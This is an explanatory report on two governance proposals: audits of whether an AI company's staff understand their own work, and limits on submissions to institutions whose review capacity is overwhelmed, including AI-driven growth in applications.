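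The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team fixes the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, or the failure affects a critical system, the unit loses permission to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. These restrictions stay in place during an appeal. Individuals are supposed to face no punishment, because a team that fears blame has more reason to hide what it doesn't know.

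Auditors do not need to examine all of the work. If staff fail to understand a certain share of it, a sampling formula gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one part they did not understand.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

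Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits. They estimate that two auditors would need about three months and a combined 1,000 hours, while the company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to bring the auditors in and give them access. That seems manageable for a large AI company. But few outsiders have the expertise to do the audits, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditors may get lenient ones.

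Nobody has yet tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. If a pilot found very few gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors were bad at finding gaps. The proposed rules also don't treat errors of scientific judgement as failures, so a researcher who understood an unfair experiment and could explain it clearly might pass, with the flaw noted among the auditors' recommendations.

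### Limiting how much arrives

Every other check takes somebody's time, and an institution that accepts unlimited submissions can run out of it. Naito argues that hiring more reviewers postpones this by less than one might expect. Suppose reviewers have just enough time for the present load of 100 hours a week, and the load grows by 30 per cent a year. It reaches 130 hours after one year, 169 after two and 220 after three. If the institution doubles its capacity to 200 hours and then keeps it fixed, the time gained is

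t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Doubling the number of reviewers again adds only another 2.6 years. A tool that permanently halves the time needed for each item has the same effect, and even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load gives only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more. If the load grows at 15 per cent a year, one doubling of capacity lasts about five years.

The algebra is sound, but the 30 per cent figure is an illustration, and real growth may not stay constant. Adding the same number of reviewers every year would delay the overload further but not prevent it. Capacity could keep up only if it grew by at least the same percentage as the load every year. The argument is meant for open fields such as patent examination and journals, not for a hospital that controls its own caseload.

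More accurate AI would not necessarily solve the problem. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves the regulator's error rate. It then approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

Naito proposes limiting how many submissions each verified person may make, and how many hours reviewers spend in each period. A score based on countable features, such as pages and patent claims, would identify unusually demanding submissions without anyone judging their content. Submitters could exceed the ordinary limits by giving something up for each extra item, ideally their own time, since the rich could easily pay a fee. In Naito's example, submitters wait at an office that checks identity documents. If the base wait is two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold score would require a 16-hour wait. Naito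 presents this as proof that such a scheme is possible and does not recommend it as it stands.

In Naito's simulations, which used assumed rather than measured inputs, the combined scheme typically delayed overload by three years more than hiring and training alone. The advantage disappeared in most cases if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. The limit on the number of submissions is more robust, although applicants can respond by making each submission longer. Even with the whole scheme, about half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the typical case. These measures only protect reviewers' time to check submissions and don't show whether any submission is correct.

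The scheme raises ethical problems because it burdens people who may have done nothing to cause the overload. Waiting is hardest for people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries, while a wealthy applicant can hire others to wait. Checking identities creates personal records that institutions must protect. Delay can also defeat the purpose of applying, and limits would be especially hard to justify in courts, where access is a right. Naito replies that overloaded institutions already ration attention, through hurried reading and reliance on reputation, and that this also harms applicants without connections. That is a good argument for making the rationing explicit, but it doesn't show that this scheme would be fairer.

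Simple limits on submissions are already in use. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each person to two submissions a month. Public institutions have found limits harder to impose. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that automatically allowed up to 25 claims per application, but applicants challenged it in court and the office withdrew it two years later.
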